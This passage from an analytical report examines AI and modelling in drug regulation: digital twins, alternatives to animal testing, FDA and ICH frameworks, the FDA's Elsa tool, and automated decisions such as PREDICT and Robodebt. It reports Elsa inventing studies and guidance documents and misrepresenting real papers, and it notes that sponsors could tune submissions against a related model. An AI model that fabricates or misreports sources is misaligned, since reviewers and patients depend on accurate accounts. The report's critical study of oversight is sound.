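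The prediction had some basis, since laboratory experiments had already shown that some kratom compounds activate the receptor. But the claim that they act "just like opioids" depended on those experiments and on evidence from users, and the model could not make up for weaknesses in either.

Marks criticises Ellis and colleagues for not discussing the public health risks of biased or inaccurate predictions. A mistake does little harm if a laboratory only uses the prediction to choose which compound to test next, as with ToxCast, but it may affect millions of people if the prediction helps to make a substance illegal.

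### Digital twins in control groups

In drug trials, a digital twin is a prediction of how a particular participant would fare without the new drug. Developers train a model on data from patients in past trials of treatments for the same disease. When a participant joins, doctors record details such as age, test results and severity of symptoms, which the model uses to predict how the disease would progress on a placebo.

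By adjusting for each patient's predicted outcome, statisticians can reach the same precision in a randomised trial with fewer participants. Patients worsen at widely different rates, which can hide a drug's effect. If the correlation between predicted and actual outcomes is r, the predictions account for a share r² of the variation and leave 1 − r². The number of participants needed falls in proportion to the remaining variation.

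| Correlation r | Variation removed | Participants needed instead of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 9% | 364 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 300 |
| 0.7 | 49% | 204 |

The saving is often smaller, because statisticians can already adjust for simple facts such as how ill each patient was at the start. If those facts have a correlation of 0.4 with the outcome, an analysis that adjusts for them needs only 336 participants. A digital twin with a correlation of 0.5 reduces the number by another 36, or about 11 percent.

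A sponsor can also shrink only the placebo group. If the model's predictions correlate with outcomes at 0.5, a trial with 200 people on the drug and 120 on placebo is as precise as an unadjusted trial with 200 in each group. That may help recruitment, since most patients would rather get the drug. Carroll reports in *Expediting Drug Development of Novel Therapeutics*, a post from Vanderbilt Law School, that better models could cut control groups by 75 percent or more. The figure comes from podcast interviews with the chief executive of Unlearn.AI, which sells the technology. To cut a placebo group from 200 to 50 without losing precision, the correlation would have to be about 0.77, which would be hard to achieve for a disease as variable as Alzheimer's.

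If a trial replaces its control group with a model's predictions, the model's error becomes part of the drug's apparent effect. Suppose patients in past trials lost 5 points a year on a memory test, but better general care means that today's patients lose only 4. A company tests a useless drug. Its patients lose 4 points, but the model, trained on the old trials, predicts 5, so the drug appears to prevent a point of decline. Enrolling more patients makes the wrong answer look more certain. In a randomised trial, the placebo group would also have lost 4 points, and the drug would have shown no effect. A poor model still wastes much of the hoped-for saving when there is a control group, but its error is not mistaken for an effect of the drug.

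The European Medicines Agency (EMA) issued a favourable opinion on "prognostic covariate adjustment" in September 2022. Carroll describes the opinion as permitting digital twins in trials for Alzheimer's disease. The method is the statistical adjustment described above, so the opinion does not support companies that want to drop their control groups.

The FDA has taken a similar position in at least one case, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells' *FDA's evolving regulatory framework for AI use*. A sponsor wanted to use digital twins to shrink the placebo groups in its Phase 2 and Phase 3 trials. FDA staff rated the model's influence as high, because the model alone determined each patient's predicted score. They rated the consequence of a wrong decision as low, because they expected the model to have little effect on bias or on the chance of a false positive result. That rating makes sense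 only because the trials kept their randomised placebo groups. The staff agreed to the use of the model in an exploratory analysis in Phase 2 and possibly in the main analysis in Phase 3. They also asked whether the training data represented the patients the sponsor planned to enrol, and whether the model would give the same patient the same score each time.

### The retreat from animal testing

Before 2022, federal drug law named animal tests among the evidence the FDA could require before human trials. The FDA Modernization Act 2.0, which Congress passed in 2022 as part of a large spending law, replaced this wording with "nonclinical tests", a category that still includes animal tests, along with cell tests, computer models and "organ chips", small devices lined with living human cells. The act allows companies to propose alternatives to animal tests, but the FDA can still refuse any it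 finds unconvincing.

In April 2025 the FDA announced a plan to phase out animal testing for monoclonal antibodies and some other drugs. Monoclonal antibodies are a sensible place to start because they are designed to attach to human proteins and may not attach to the animal versions. The agency's accompanying roadmap did not itself abolish any legal requirement.

In March 2026, the FDA (2026) issued draft guidance on "new approach methodologies", its term for alternatives to animal tests. According to the summary in the National Law Review's *Beyond Animal Testing* (2026), a developer should state which decision the method will support and show that it reflects the relevant human biology, gives reproducible results, and performs well enough for the purpose. A method without formal validation can still count as part of the evidence. The agency has also published a database of alternatives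 that companies have used, but warns that inclusion does not mean general approval.

On 22 September 2026 the FDA published a rule that replaces many references to "animal" studies in its regulations with "nonclinical" ones. It expects the rule to take effect on 4 February 2027, unless significant objections lead the agency to withdraw it. The agency says the change adds no testing requirements and that animal studies may remain important where harm arises from interactions between organs. A cell test could miss such harm, for example if the liver turns a harmless drug into a substance that damages the kidneys.

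Members of Congress have tried to speed this up. In the previous Congress, the Senate passed the *FDA Modernization Act 3.0*, which would have given the FDA a year to write the 2022 change into its regulations. The House passed its own *FDA Modernization Act 3.0* (2026) on 20 July 2026. The September rule already covers much of what is in the House bill, so the main effect of enacting it might be to make the policy harder for a later administration to reverse.

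### The seven-step framework and ICH M15

A sponsor that wants to rely on a model needs to know how much evidence the regulator will expect. In January 2025 the FDA proposed an answer for AI in its *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025). It borrowed the main ideas from V&V 40, the standard for device models, and set out seven steps:

1. Define the question the model will help to answer.
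2. Define the context of use, including what other evidence will bear on the question.
3. Assess the risk from the model's influence and the decision's consequence, as in V&V 40.
4. Plan how to show that the model is credible for this use.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Record the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is good enough for this use.

The FDA illustrates the first three steps with two hypothetical drugs. Drug A can cause a life-threatening reaction, so participants in earlier trials spent 24 hours in hospital after each dose. The sponsor now wants an AI model to identify low-risk participants who can go home. The model alone would decide, without human supervision, and a mistake could kill somebody, so influence, consequence and overall risk are all high. The FDA does not rule out this use in the example, but the sponsor would have to meet stricter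 performance criteria and disclose more about the model.

Drug B comes in vials, and an AI camera system checks whether each vial contains the right amount. A wrong amount could lead to a wrong dose, so the consequence of an error is high. But workers also measure a sample of vials from every batch, so the FDA rates the AI model's influence as low and the overall risk as medium.

The influence rating seems too low for rare faults. If 1 percent of the vials in a batch are wrongly filled and workers measure 20 vials from the batch, the sample has about an 82 percent chance of containing no faulty vial. The sample is a good check on whether the whole batch is badly filled, but the camera is the only check on most individual vials. Random audits of a machine reviewer can also miss rare errors.

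The framework does not cover AI that companies use to discover drugs. It also excludes AI for office work, such as drafting an application, provided the work doesn't affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of study results. The FDA still listed the framework as a draft in late July 2026. That month Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, reported that the departures of Marty Makary and the agency's chief AI officer had raised doubts about how quickly its AI plans would proceed. The acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, said AI remained a top priority.

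ICH M15, unlike the seven-step draft, is final. ICH's regulatory members adopted it on 29 January 2026, and it took effect in the EU on 23 July, according to the European Medicines Agency's *ICH M15 Guideline on general principles for model-informed drug development* (2026). The FDA adopted it in June through *M15 General Principles for Model-Informed Drug Development* (2026), which does not bind companies or the agency. M15 covers dosing models, models of disease progression, and AI, so the same AI model can fall under both M15 and the draft.

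The two frameworks assess risk in much the same way. M15 adds a rating for "model impact", which is how far the sponsor's plan departs from what regulators normally expect. A dosing model that replaces the fifth of five similar interaction studies would probably be rated low, while one that replaces the only efficacy trial would be rated high. Sponsors should set the technical criteria for judging a model in advance, which makes it harder to loosen them after a disappointing result.

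The ratings are a matter of judgement, as under V&V 40, and M15 gives no formula for combining influence and consequence when they differ. A multidisciplinary team has to justify each rating and decide whether the model's results count as evidence. *Artificial Intelligence In Life Sciences* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes review by a qualified person as the legal backstop for AI-generated evidence. It warns that a company that submits fabricated AI data without checking it may be making a material misrepresentation to the FDA, even if it didn't intend to.

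### Should simulation become obligatory?

In the editorial *In Silico Research Is Rewriting the Rules of Drug Development*, Lakhan (2025) calls every unnecessary human or animal trial "a moral failure" and predicts that within ten years, failing to run simulated trials may be malpractice. Lakhan works for Click Therapeutics, which develops software as medical treatment, and the editorial lists such products among those that would benefit most.

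Lakhan argues that it is wrong to expose people or animals to experimental risk when a validated simulation could answer the question, and that because such simulations now exist, researchers have a duty to use them. Most people would accept the first premise. The second, that such simulations exist, is true for some questions, such as certain interactions between drugs, but Lakhan treats it as true of drug development in general.

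The evidence for that general claim is weak. Lakhan writes that the FDA has accepted simulated data as primary evidence in select cases involving drugs, but cites the agency's guidance on medical devices. The editorial also calls the April 2025 announcement a "historic ruling", although it was a plan.

Lakhan's main example is Alzheimer's disease. Several drugs that target amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains, failed in large trials after promising earlier results. Lakhan thinks simulations could have identified the failures sooner, saving years and billions of dollars. But a model would have needed the right relationship between amyloid and memory to predict that removing amyloid would not help patients, and researchers ran the trials largely because they didn't know that relationship. Modellers who shared the common view at the time, that removing amyloid would help, would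 probably have built it into their software, and the simulation would then have predicted success.

Despite the rhetoric, Lakhan still expects promising drugs to go through human trials, though smaller ones. Requiring companies to simulate a drug before a trial is much easier to defend than letting them skip the trial. Simulating several doses first might spare volunteers the worst ones, and the predictions would still be tested in real patients before the drug went on sale. Small companies might object to the cost, and compulsory simulation could become a formality if nobody had validated the model for that drug.

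Epstein and Niazi, writing for the Petrie-Flom Center, propose a better test for which trials to keep. Under this test, regulators would state the uncertainty each major requirement is meant to resolve and accept a model that can resolve it. They also want models checked against outcomes in real patients, since agreement with another model proves little. The table applies their test to several questions about a drug.

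| Question | How well scientists understand the mechanism | Past results to check the model against | Would a later test reveal a mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does this impurity cause mutations in bacteria? | Fairly well | Many | Usually not |
| Will the drug cause torsades? | Fairly well | Few | Often, from heart tracings in trials |
| How far will another medicine raise the drug's level in the blood? | Well, for the main enzymes | Many | Sometimes, from blood tests in later trials |
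| How would this patient fare on placebo? | Varies with the disease | Past trials, where they exist | Yes, if the trial keeps a control group |
| Will the first drug of its kind help patients? | Poorly | None for this kind of drug | Not before sale, if the model replaces the trial |
| Will the drug cause a rare harm that nobody has thought of? | Not at all | None | Mostly after the drug is on sale |

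The amount of human testing that a given kind of drug needs can change over time. Once several drugs that lower the same protein have gone through full trials, researchers may know how much patients benefit from a given reduction in that protein. They could then predict the next such drug's effect fairly well, and a smaller trial might be enough to confirm it.

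## How the FDA uses AI in its own reviews

FDA reviewers can now ask an AI system to find, summarise and analyse a sponsor's simulations or the results of ordinary trials. The FDA says that most of its staff use such tools and that people still make every regulatory decision. The second claim matters more for supervision, but outsiders cannot easily check it because it depends on what reviewers do between reading the AI's answer and signing their own work.

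### From a pilot to a platform

In May 2025 the FDA announced that it had finished its first pilot of AI-assisted scientific review. Marty Makary, then the commissioner, gave every center until the end of June to adopt the technology. The FDA launched its AI tool, Elsa, on 2 June. It listed summarising reports of side effects, comparing drug labels and writing database code among Elsa's first uses.

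Elsa originally ran on Claude, a language model from Anthropic. *FDA's Elsa AI tool gets mixed response from some staff* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reported that when two senior officials asked Elsa who ran the agency, it named a former commissioner because its information stopped at April 2024. A reviewer explained in NOTUS's *‘They Have To Figure Out If They Can Trust The Software’* that Elsa also had no access to the agency's files, to protect patient privacy. Staff had to upload whatever they wanted it to read.

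In December 2025 the FDA gave all employees tools for building agents, which are AI systems that plan and carry out multi-step tasks. It expected agents to help with premarket product reviews, "review validation", inspections and meetings. Staff could choose whether to use them.

Elsa switched from Anthropic's Claude to Google's Gemini in 2026. President Trump had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after a dispute over military use of its models, and in March the FDA's parent department told employees to stop using Claude. NOTUS's *HHS Tells Employees to Stop Using Anthropic’s Claude* quotes an FDA employee who complained that reviewers had spent a year learning to write prompts, the instructions a user gives a model, and that the switch would "wipe out 18 months of efforts". The switch also affects supervision, because people who use a model every day learn where it tends to go wrong,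 and some of that knowledge is useless with a different model.

The FDA (2026) made its biggest technical change on 6 May 2026, when it released Elsa 4.0 and HALO, a data platform that merges more than 40 sources of application and submission data. The agency also began connecting the two, so that staff would no longer have to upload documents for each conversation. Elsa 4.0 can also analyse figures, draw charts, read scanned pages, write documents and run agents that staff design.

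The agency's latest description of its use of AI dates from 16 November 2026, after a presidential order had told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", without changing what the term covers. On a page called *FDA and Super Intelligence*, the FDA (2026) describes its tools as designed to help employees. National Law Review's *FDA Publishes Update on Use of “Super Intelligence” in Human Foods Program* (2026) reports that staff may use AI in an "assistive capacity" for reviews, inspections and investigations, and that two councils oversee and support its use. Akin Gump's *FDA Announces AI Councils Amid Calls for Greater Agency Transparency* (2025) had described the councils sixteen months earlier. One, the only one with much bearing on how reviewers work, would deal with the agency's own use of AI, and the other with policy on AI in the products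 it regulates.

### How a question reaches the files

Senior officials explained the system at a food and drug law conference in 2026. Turow, in *Report From FDLI Annual Meeting*, summarised their account for the law firm Skadden. Combined with the usual design of such systems, it suggests that a query works roughly like this:

1. The reviewer types a question. Access controls determine which data that person may reach, for example by separating the drug center's files from those of the center for vaccines and gene therapies.
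2. Software searches the permitted files for passages that seem relevant.
3. The passages travel to the language model through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to databases, which lets the agency keep a record of what the model retrieved.
4. The model receives the question and the passages together and writes an answer. This method is called retrieval-augmented generation. The FDA does not retrain the model on sponsors' data, so the passages do not become part of it.
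5. The reviewer reads the answer and should check it against the passages.

Having a model search the application and cite its sources makes invention less likely and easier to detect than asking it to answer from memory. The weak point is the search. Suppose an application contains four cases of serious liver damage. Three appear in the text as "liver injury", and the fourth appears only as an abnormal enzyme level in a laboratory table. If the search finds only the first three, the model will describe them accurately and cite a correct source for each. A reviewer who follows every link will confirm everything in the answer and still miss the fourth case. Finding the right passage was also much of the difficulty in the drug-label test by Xiong and colleagues.

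HALO makes the problem harder to see because it puts more than 40 sources behind one search box, so a reviewer may not know which ones the software searched or skipped. A reviewer who uploaded a file to the first version of Elsa at least knew which file the answer came from. Athni (2026), in *US Food and Drug Administration Shifts to AI-Enhanced Regulatory Review*, adds that mistakes in retrieval or summary, which used to stay within one query, can now spread through a whole review.

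The merger also makes it harder for the FDA to follow the law that bars it from using one company's application to inform its review of another's. Turow thinks staff might now combine such data by accident, which was difficult in the clumsy old systems. A company whose trade secret helped a competitor this way might never find out.

The FDA has an automated framework, REN Bench, for checking language models' outputs against the agency's own data. Turow gives no results from it. Managers can use such a test to learn how often the system errs, which is useful for a person over the loop, but a reviewer can't use it to determine whether a particular answer is wrong.

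### Where AI enters a review

Hogan Lovells' *How FDA itself is using AI* describes pilots in which software scans thousands of pages to identify their contents, contradictions and data that need an expert's attention. *FDA Renews and Expands its Pumas Software Licenses*, an announcement by the company PumasAI, describes modelling software that FDA scientists may use for regulatory review. According to the announcement, the next version includes AI agents. The table shows where each known use fits in the steps of a review.

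| Step | Reported use of AI | Who describes it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness check | Sorting submissions and locating their contents, in pilots | Hogan Lovells |
| Summary | Condensing side-effect reports and published studies | FDA, Turow |
| Data verification | Finding contradictions; comparing test reports with technical standards | Hogan Lovells, Al-Faruque |
| Reanalysis | Calculations and charts in Elsa 4.0; drug modelling with agents | FDA, PumasAI |
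| Specialist assessment | Helping to assess from published studies how toxic a substance is | Turow |
| Weighing of benefit and risk | None reported | |
| Decision | None reported | |
| Reasons | Drafting documents and letters to companies | FDA, NOTUS |

The toxicity work requires the most expert judgement of these uses, and Steven Musser, the official who presented it, was frank about its limits. An AI tool might report that 100 papers find a substance dangerous and three do not, without assessing the quality of the studies. Three careful studies can outweigh 100 poor ones, so a toxicologist who relied on the count could reach the wrong conclusion even if the count was accurate. Turow adds that answers can vary from one query to the next, as they did in Suzuki's experiment with device documents.

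The last row deserves attention too, because Dooling's objection to machine-drafted reasons applies directly to any document that starts as Elsa's draft.

Some reviewers apparently use AI more safely. Citizen Portal's *FDA outlines AI governance* (2026) describes a pilot in which staff reviewing plans for studying cancer drugs in children test their prompts against past reviews, then run the AI alongside an ordinary review. The article is a machine-written summary of an FDA meeting, so it is a weak source. If the summary is right, these reviewers still do the full review themselves and can see where the AI differs. They also save no time, so the arrangement is unlikely to continue after the pilot.

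### Percentages and minutes

In December 2025 the FDA said, citing internal data, that more than 70 percent of its staff used Elsa voluntarily. In spring 2026 Walsh said regular use of generative AI had risen to above 80 percent, from about one percent in early 2025, according to The Decoder's *FDA bets on AI and cloud monitoring for clinical trials*. In April 2026 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., told a House committee that more than 90 percent of FDA reviewers were using AI tools, according to Hogan Lovells.

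These figures don't form a trend, because the first counts users of one tool, the second counts users of any such tool, and the third covers only reviewers. They also don't distinguish between using AI to tidy up meeting notes and using it to assess a trial. According to Makary, most staff in July 2025 were using Elsa for its "organization abilities", such as finding studies and summarising meetings.

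The claims that AI saves time rest on anecdotes. In the May 2025 announcement, Jinzhong Liu, a deputy director in the drug center, said he could do tasks in minutes that used to take three days. In June, Makary quoted an unnamed reviewer, possibly Liu, as saying that two or three days of work now took six minutes. The Decoder also reports a claim that early pilots cut administrative tasks from ten days to 20 minutes.

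Nobody has said whether the six minutes include checking the result. If a task took three eight-hour days and the AI does it in six minutes, it saves more than 99 percent of the time. The saving falls to about two-thirds if a reviewer then needs a full day to verify the result. That would still be excellent, but an agency that planned its staffing on the first figure would leave no time for the verification it promises.

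Staff used to spend about half their time gathering information from guidance, past decisions and submissions, according to an estimate from the conference. If AI made that gathering ten times faster, a 100-hour job would take 55 hours, so even this speedup would not quite double a reviewer's output.

The most precise figure concerns work outside product review. The FDA must black out trade secrets before releasing documents requested under the Freedom of Information Act, and officials said that AI-assisted redaction was 98 percent accurate. What that figure means depends on what they counted. If 2 percent of the passages in a file are secret, software that blacked out nothing would still handle 98 percent of them correctly. It would be more useful to know how many secrets the software missed and how much harmless text it hid.

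These figures come from officials and announcements, with no explanation of how any of them were calculated. A usage figure based on login records may well be accurate, but the speed and accuracy figures can't yet justify reducing human checking.

### Invented studies

In July 2025, CNN reported that six current and former FDA officials, speaking anonymously, had said Elsa was useful for meeting notes, summaries and email templates. But according to Mad in America's *FDA's Artificial Intelligence is Supposed to Revolutionize Drug Approvals*, three current employees and documents that CNN saw also described Elsa citing studies that did not exist or misrepresenting real ones. One employee complained that "anything that you don’t have time to double-check is unreliable".

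Makary said he had not heard those specific concerns and stressed that using Elsa and training for it were both voluntary. A spokesperson for the FDA's parent department said CNN had taken information out of context and relied on "disgruntled former employees" and people who had never used the current version, according to Engadget's *FDA employees say the agency's Elsa generative AI hallucinates entire studies* (2025). That response does not account for the three employees who still worked at the FDA. Walsh conceded that Elsa, like many other language models, could produce false information. Another spokesperson told NOTUS much the same and added that the FDA had provided guardrails, disclaimers and training.

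The accounts of six anonymous officials don't show how often Elsa was wrong, and other staff had better experiences. A reviewer who spoke to Al-Faruque had uploaded test reports, asked questions about them, compared them with international standards, then checked the answers and found only two minor mistakes. The reviewer thought Elsa did better because it was working from uploaded documents. Later versions, which search the agency's files, should therefore produce fewer made-up references than the version CNN's sources described, though no published test confirms this.

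NOTUS reported that a reviewer had stopped using Elsa to draft letters to drug companies because it cited FDA guidance documents that did not exist. One quotation was convincing enough that colleagues searched the agency's network for the cited document. They didn't find it, so the error went no further, but they lost time searching.

An invented study is fairly easy to catch because a search will not find it. A misrepresented study is more dangerous because the paper is real, and only someone who reads it will notice that it does not support the claim. Reviewers short of time are likely to stop once they have confirmed that the paper exists.

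### "Every stage"

When it released Elsa 4.0, the FDA said that human experts "verify all inputs, analytic processes, and output implementation". This can't be literally true, because nobody can follow the billions of calculations behind a language model's answer, and anyone who verified all the inputs would have to read the files that Elsa is meant to save them from reading. A spokesperson made a more plausible claim in December 2025, quoted in Tobacco Reporter's *FDA Deploys Agentic AI to Assist Regulatory Reviews*. He said that staff review and validate all AI outputs before they become part of any official regulatory action, and that agents make no regulatory decisions.

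It is doubtful that staff have time to check Elsa's output carefully. The Department of Health and Human Services dismissed about 3,500 FDA employees in April 2025 and began rehiring some of them the next month. Athni warns that such cuts can suddenly leave the agency with too few people to do this checking. Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*, reported in November that the agency was still recovering. The staff shortage that makes AI attractive also makes careful checking less likely, and De-Arteaga and colleagues cite evidence that people rely on automation more when they are short of time.

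Anthony Lee, president of the union chapter that covers 9,000 FDA workers, told Law360 in June 2025 that many employees had begun training only the previous week, around the time of the launch. He had no answers about what guardrails were in place against bias. By March 2026 reviewers had received a year of instruction in writing prompts, according to the employee who regretted the loss of Claude. Recognising a bad answer from a model is a different skill from getting a good one, and in Skitka's flight-simulator experiment even training aimed directly at automation bias reduced only one of two kinds of error.

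Logging is the most promising part of the system. The record of what the model retrieved would let an auditor trace where an answer came from, and PumasAI says one of its tools saves every prompt and line of code so that others can rerun the work. Neither record shows that a person examined the result. The agency could get some evidence of that by recording how often reviewers open the passages behind an answer. If they did so for one answer in 50, it would be hard to maintain the claim that answers are verified at every stage.

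Sponsors learn little about how AI affected their own applications. The lawyers Chew and Yang (2026) complained in *Elsa's AI Model Migration* that the change from Claude to Gemini happened quickly and with little transparency. Officials had said publicly that the FDA did not use AI for enforcement or external communications, but at the 2026 conference some acknowledged using it in connection with warning letters about drug promotion. Turow therefore advises companies to look for signs of AI reasoning in the letters they receive.

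She also advises companies to run their submissions through AI before filing. This is sensible, but it makes the earlier worry about gaming much more immediate. Elsa now runs on Gemini, which Google also sells to the public, so a sponsor can test different wordings on a system closely related to the one the FDA will use to review the file. Companies that apply in Europe may have to prepare for a second system, because the European Medicines Agency has its own AI initiative, Regulus.

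The White House's rules for high-impact AI seem to have had little effect on the FDA's reviews. The health department's inventory for fiscal 2025 lists nearly 450 uses of AI, and FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact’* found that only two were classed as high-impact, after the department had downgraded several others. The strictest requirements therefore applied to at most two of the FDA's uses that year. Under the test Kupor proposed for hiring, an AI summary becomes high-impact when officials merely ratify its conclusion. The department can't know whether that happens without studying how reviewers behave.

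For several months it was also unclear who was in charge of AI at the agency. Makary resigned in May 2026, and Walsh and the acting chief information officer left as well. In July Bilodeau quoted Tala Fakhouri, a specialist in AI and regulatory strategy, who could not tell what leadership or governance structure for AI remained across the agency. In September the department appointed Jared Seehafer as the first deputy commissioner for technology and AI, according to BioSpace's *Mikhail, Davis embody the FDA’s stabilization, Seehafer signals AI revolution is coming*. Congress can now question a named official about how the system performs.

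### The standard for manufacturers

The FDA's requirements for companies are more definite. In April 2026 the agency sent a warning letter to a drug manufacturer that had used AI to write product specifications, procedures and production records. National Law Review's *FDA Warns Against “Over-Reliance” on AI Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2026) quotes the letter's main requirement, that an authorised person from the company's quality unit must review and clear "any output or recommendations from an AI agent". Michael Davis, then acting head of the drug center, added that the review must happen before anyone acts on the output, and that the agency would treat over-reliance on AI as a violation of manufacturing rules.

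| | Manufacturers | The FDA's own reviews |
|---|---|---|
| What a person must check | Any output or recommendation | Outputs that become part of an official action |
| Who checks | An authorised expert from the quality unit | FDA staff |
| When | Before anyone acts on it | Before it enters the official action |
| How thoroughly | Not specified | Not specified |
| If nobody checks | A violation the FDA can punish | No stated penalty |

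The difference in the first row matters in practice. Suppose a reviewer asks Elsa whether a file mentions seizures, Elsa wrongly answers no, and the reviewer moves on to other questions. Under the FDA's description of its own practice, nobody has to validate that answer, because it never appears in an official document. The rule for manufacturers would require someone to validate it, because moving on is a way of acting on the output.

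There are reasons to be stricter with manufacturers than with the FDA. A wrong specification can go straight into thousands of tablets, whereas colleagues and a signing official can still catch a reviewer's mistake. Manufacturers also save money by skipping checks. But the FDA's review is supposed to catch the errors that companies miss. A company also has to satisfy an inspector that it did its checks, while the public mostly has to trust that the agency did its own.

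Neither standard specifies how much checking is enough. The National Law Review article suggests that the amount needed might fall as evidence of a tool's reliability grows, but notes that a quality manager who could be held responsible for a violation has little reason to cut back on review until the FDA confirms this. The same approach would suit the FDA's own reviewers, provided the agency published the evidence that justified lighter checks.

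### Deciding what people look at

Neither the FDA nor the employees who spoke to reporters have described a drug or device approval issued without a human decision. An approval made entirely by Elsa would contradict what the agency has said about the system. The FDA does release some imported goods automatically, but that doesn't involve reviewing an application for a new product.

One step of a review can go unsupervised even when a person decides on the approval. When Elsa selects ten passages from a submission and the reviewer reads only those, the selection affects the review without anyone checking it. Hogan Lovells tells sponsors to expect the FDA to query some of their materials with AI instead of reading them in full. If no query returns a page, only the software will have screened it for relevance.

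Musser said that an inspection driven entirely by AI remains theoretical. In May 2026, however, the FDA announced a pilot in which AI identifies low-risk factories that need only a one-day inspection. People still carry out these inspections, but if the software wrongly rates a factory as low-risk, they will have less time to discover the error.

The agency's pilot of real-time trials could extend this to the evidence for new drugs. AstraZeneca and Amgen, the first companies to take part, will send data to the FDA while their trials are running, so regulators can see a fever or a shrinking tumour as it happens. Walsh estimated that this could cut total trial time by 20 to 40 percent. It could also reveal a dangerous side effect months earlier. But no reviewer can watch continuous results from many trials, so software will probably have to flag the changes that need attention. Officials would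 then be on the loop, waiting for an alarm like the students in the flight simulator. If people also read a random sample of the unflagged data, the FDA would have some idea of what its software was missing.

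## Government decisions made with no human review

Governments already let software make decisions that nobody checks individually. Most of these systems are much simpler than Elsa and follow rules that people wrote in advance. Australia lets companies put low-risk medicines on the market through an online form, and the FDA's computers release many imported goods on arrival. Australia and Michigan also used automated welfare systems to demand money from hundreds of thousands of people, often wrongly.

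### Medicines that companies list themselves

Australians can buy thousands of vitamins, herbal remedies and other low-risk medicines that no official assessed before they went on sale. A company applies online to the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), the country's medicines regulator, and certifies that its product meets the legal requirements for safety, quality and efficacy. The product then enters the national register automatically, as the TGA explains in a consultation on permitted health claims.

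Officials use their judgement earlier, when they decide what the form will accept. A listed medicine may contain only ingredients on one approved list and claim only uses on another. In the year to June 2025, officials approved six of eight proposed ingredients and rejected all three proposed uses, according to the TGA's annual figures (2026). Companies listed 2,143 new medicines that year. New prescription drugs on the standard route took a median of 196 working days to approve. However, software also approves a few very low-risk changes to prescription drugs. For example, a company that wants to remove a disused factory from a drug's entry gets approval as soon as it submits the form and pays the fee.

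The regulator checks some listed medicines afterwards. In the same year it completed 131 compliance reviews, equal to about 1 percent of the roughly 12,000 medicines on the list. In 123 of those reviews it could establish whether the medicine complied, and 71 of those medicines, or 58 percent, did not. Companies withdrew 32 of the 71 and the regulator cancelled four. The other 35 stayed on the register after the companies dealt with the problem.

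The regulator picks many medicines on suspicion, for instance after a complaint or because the company has broken rules before, so the 58 percent is not an error rate for the whole list. It also uses an algorithm to choose some at random, which should give a fairer picture. NutraIngredients-Asia's *Australia supplement breaches* (2020) reported breaches in nine out of ten randomly chosen products, compared with 70 percent of those the regulator had targeted. These figures are old, and small samples may explain why the random group did worse. But the figures give no reason to think that medicines nobody has reviewed comply better than the reviewed ones.

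Most of the breaches in the 2020 figures concerned labels and advertising, and only 9 percent involved health claims that lacked evidence. A few kinds of breach could injure people. Some products containing the herb valerian must carry a warning about possible liver damage, and the TGA has been looking for products that omit it. For ingredients that might contain aristolochic acids, which are poisonous, the TGA doesn't rely on the company's certificate, and the company needs clearance before it can supply a batch.

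The software can reliably check whether an ingredient is on the approved list. It can't check whether a company has the evidence it claims to hold for its product, so an honest certificate and a false one get the same result. This is probably tolerable for a weak vitamin pill, since the ingredient lists limit the harm a false certificate can do. It would be reckless for a new heart drug, where the evidence is the main thing a regulator needs to examine.

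Even this system has had trouble with unclear rules. Software also makes most decisions about later changes to listed medicines, but companies could not easily work out the rules it was applying. In August 2026 the TGA opened a consultation, *Proposed changes to support automated decision making (ADM)*, on clarifying the legal basis for those decisions and the term "restricted ingredient", which can affect whether a changed product counts as a new one.

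### Imports released on arrival

The FDA says it screens more than 32 million imported products a year, which is far too many for people to examine. Its screening system, PREDICT, gives each product in a shipment a risk score. The scoring rules use information such as the product type, country of origin, compliance records of the companies involved, past recalls and laboratory results. According to FDA slides, the system converts the score to a percentile and compares it with a threshold that depends on the import type.

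FDA's privacy assessment, *OII Predictive Risk-based Evaluation for Dynamic Import Compliance Tracking* (2026), states that products below the threshold can enter the country "without further review". The slides instead describe an officer who confirms every recommendation, but the assessment is more recent and fits the agency's public account of the process. The assessment's answer to whether PREDICT uses AI is "No". FDA's *Entry Screening Systems and Tools* states that the same system uses "automated data mining" and "pattern discovery", which many people would call AI, so the AI label is a poor guide to how much a system decides by itself.

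The best outside evidence on PREDICT comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO's *Imported Food Safety* (2016) found that, in data from 2012 to 2014, foods with higher risk scores were more likely to violate safety or labelling rules. After a new customs system came into use, the share of automatic releases rose from 26 percent in 2014 to 62 percent in 2016. If that share still held, PREDICT would now automatically release about 20 million products a year.

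The audit shows that the scores are informative, but not how many bad products get through. Inspectors physically examined only about 1 percent of imported food and concentrated on products with high scores. If one in every 1,000 released products broke a safety rule, that would be 20,000 products a year, yet inspectors would have to examine about 3,000 released products at random to have a 95 percent chance of finding even one. The FDA chooses some products for routine surveillance and could use them to estimate the number if it sampled enough low-scoring ones.

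People handle everything the system doesn't release. According to FDA's *Entry Review*, they can release a product, ask for documents, order an examination or send a detention request to a separate compliance office. In a 2022 pilot, the agency had national teams do this work instead of staff at each port. It says the teams were 70 percent faster and picked out 36 percent more high-risk products for testing.

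PREDICT can let a product in but can't refuse one. If it releases a product wrongly, the FDA can still act against the product later, although people may have eaten it by then. Imported prescription drugs have normally been through the full approval process already. PREDICT screens for suspicious shipments, which is a much narrower task than determining whether a drug works.

### Robodebt

Robodebt is the popular name for a scheme that the Australian government ran from 2015 to 2019 to recover overpaid welfare benefits. A person's benefit depended on their earnings each fortnight, but the tax office's records usually covered much longer periods. When someone did not supply payslips, the software divided the recorded income evenly over the period and calculated a debt from the average.

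A simplified example shows what went wrong. Suppose a benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar a person earns above A$100 a fortnight. A woman earns A$13,000 in six months of work, then loses her job and claims the benefit for six months, truthfully reporting no income. The software averages her pay over the year's 26 fortnights, which gives A$500 a fortnight. It then calculates that the government overpaid her by A$200 in each of her 13 fortnights on the benefit and bills her A$2,600, although she owes nothing.

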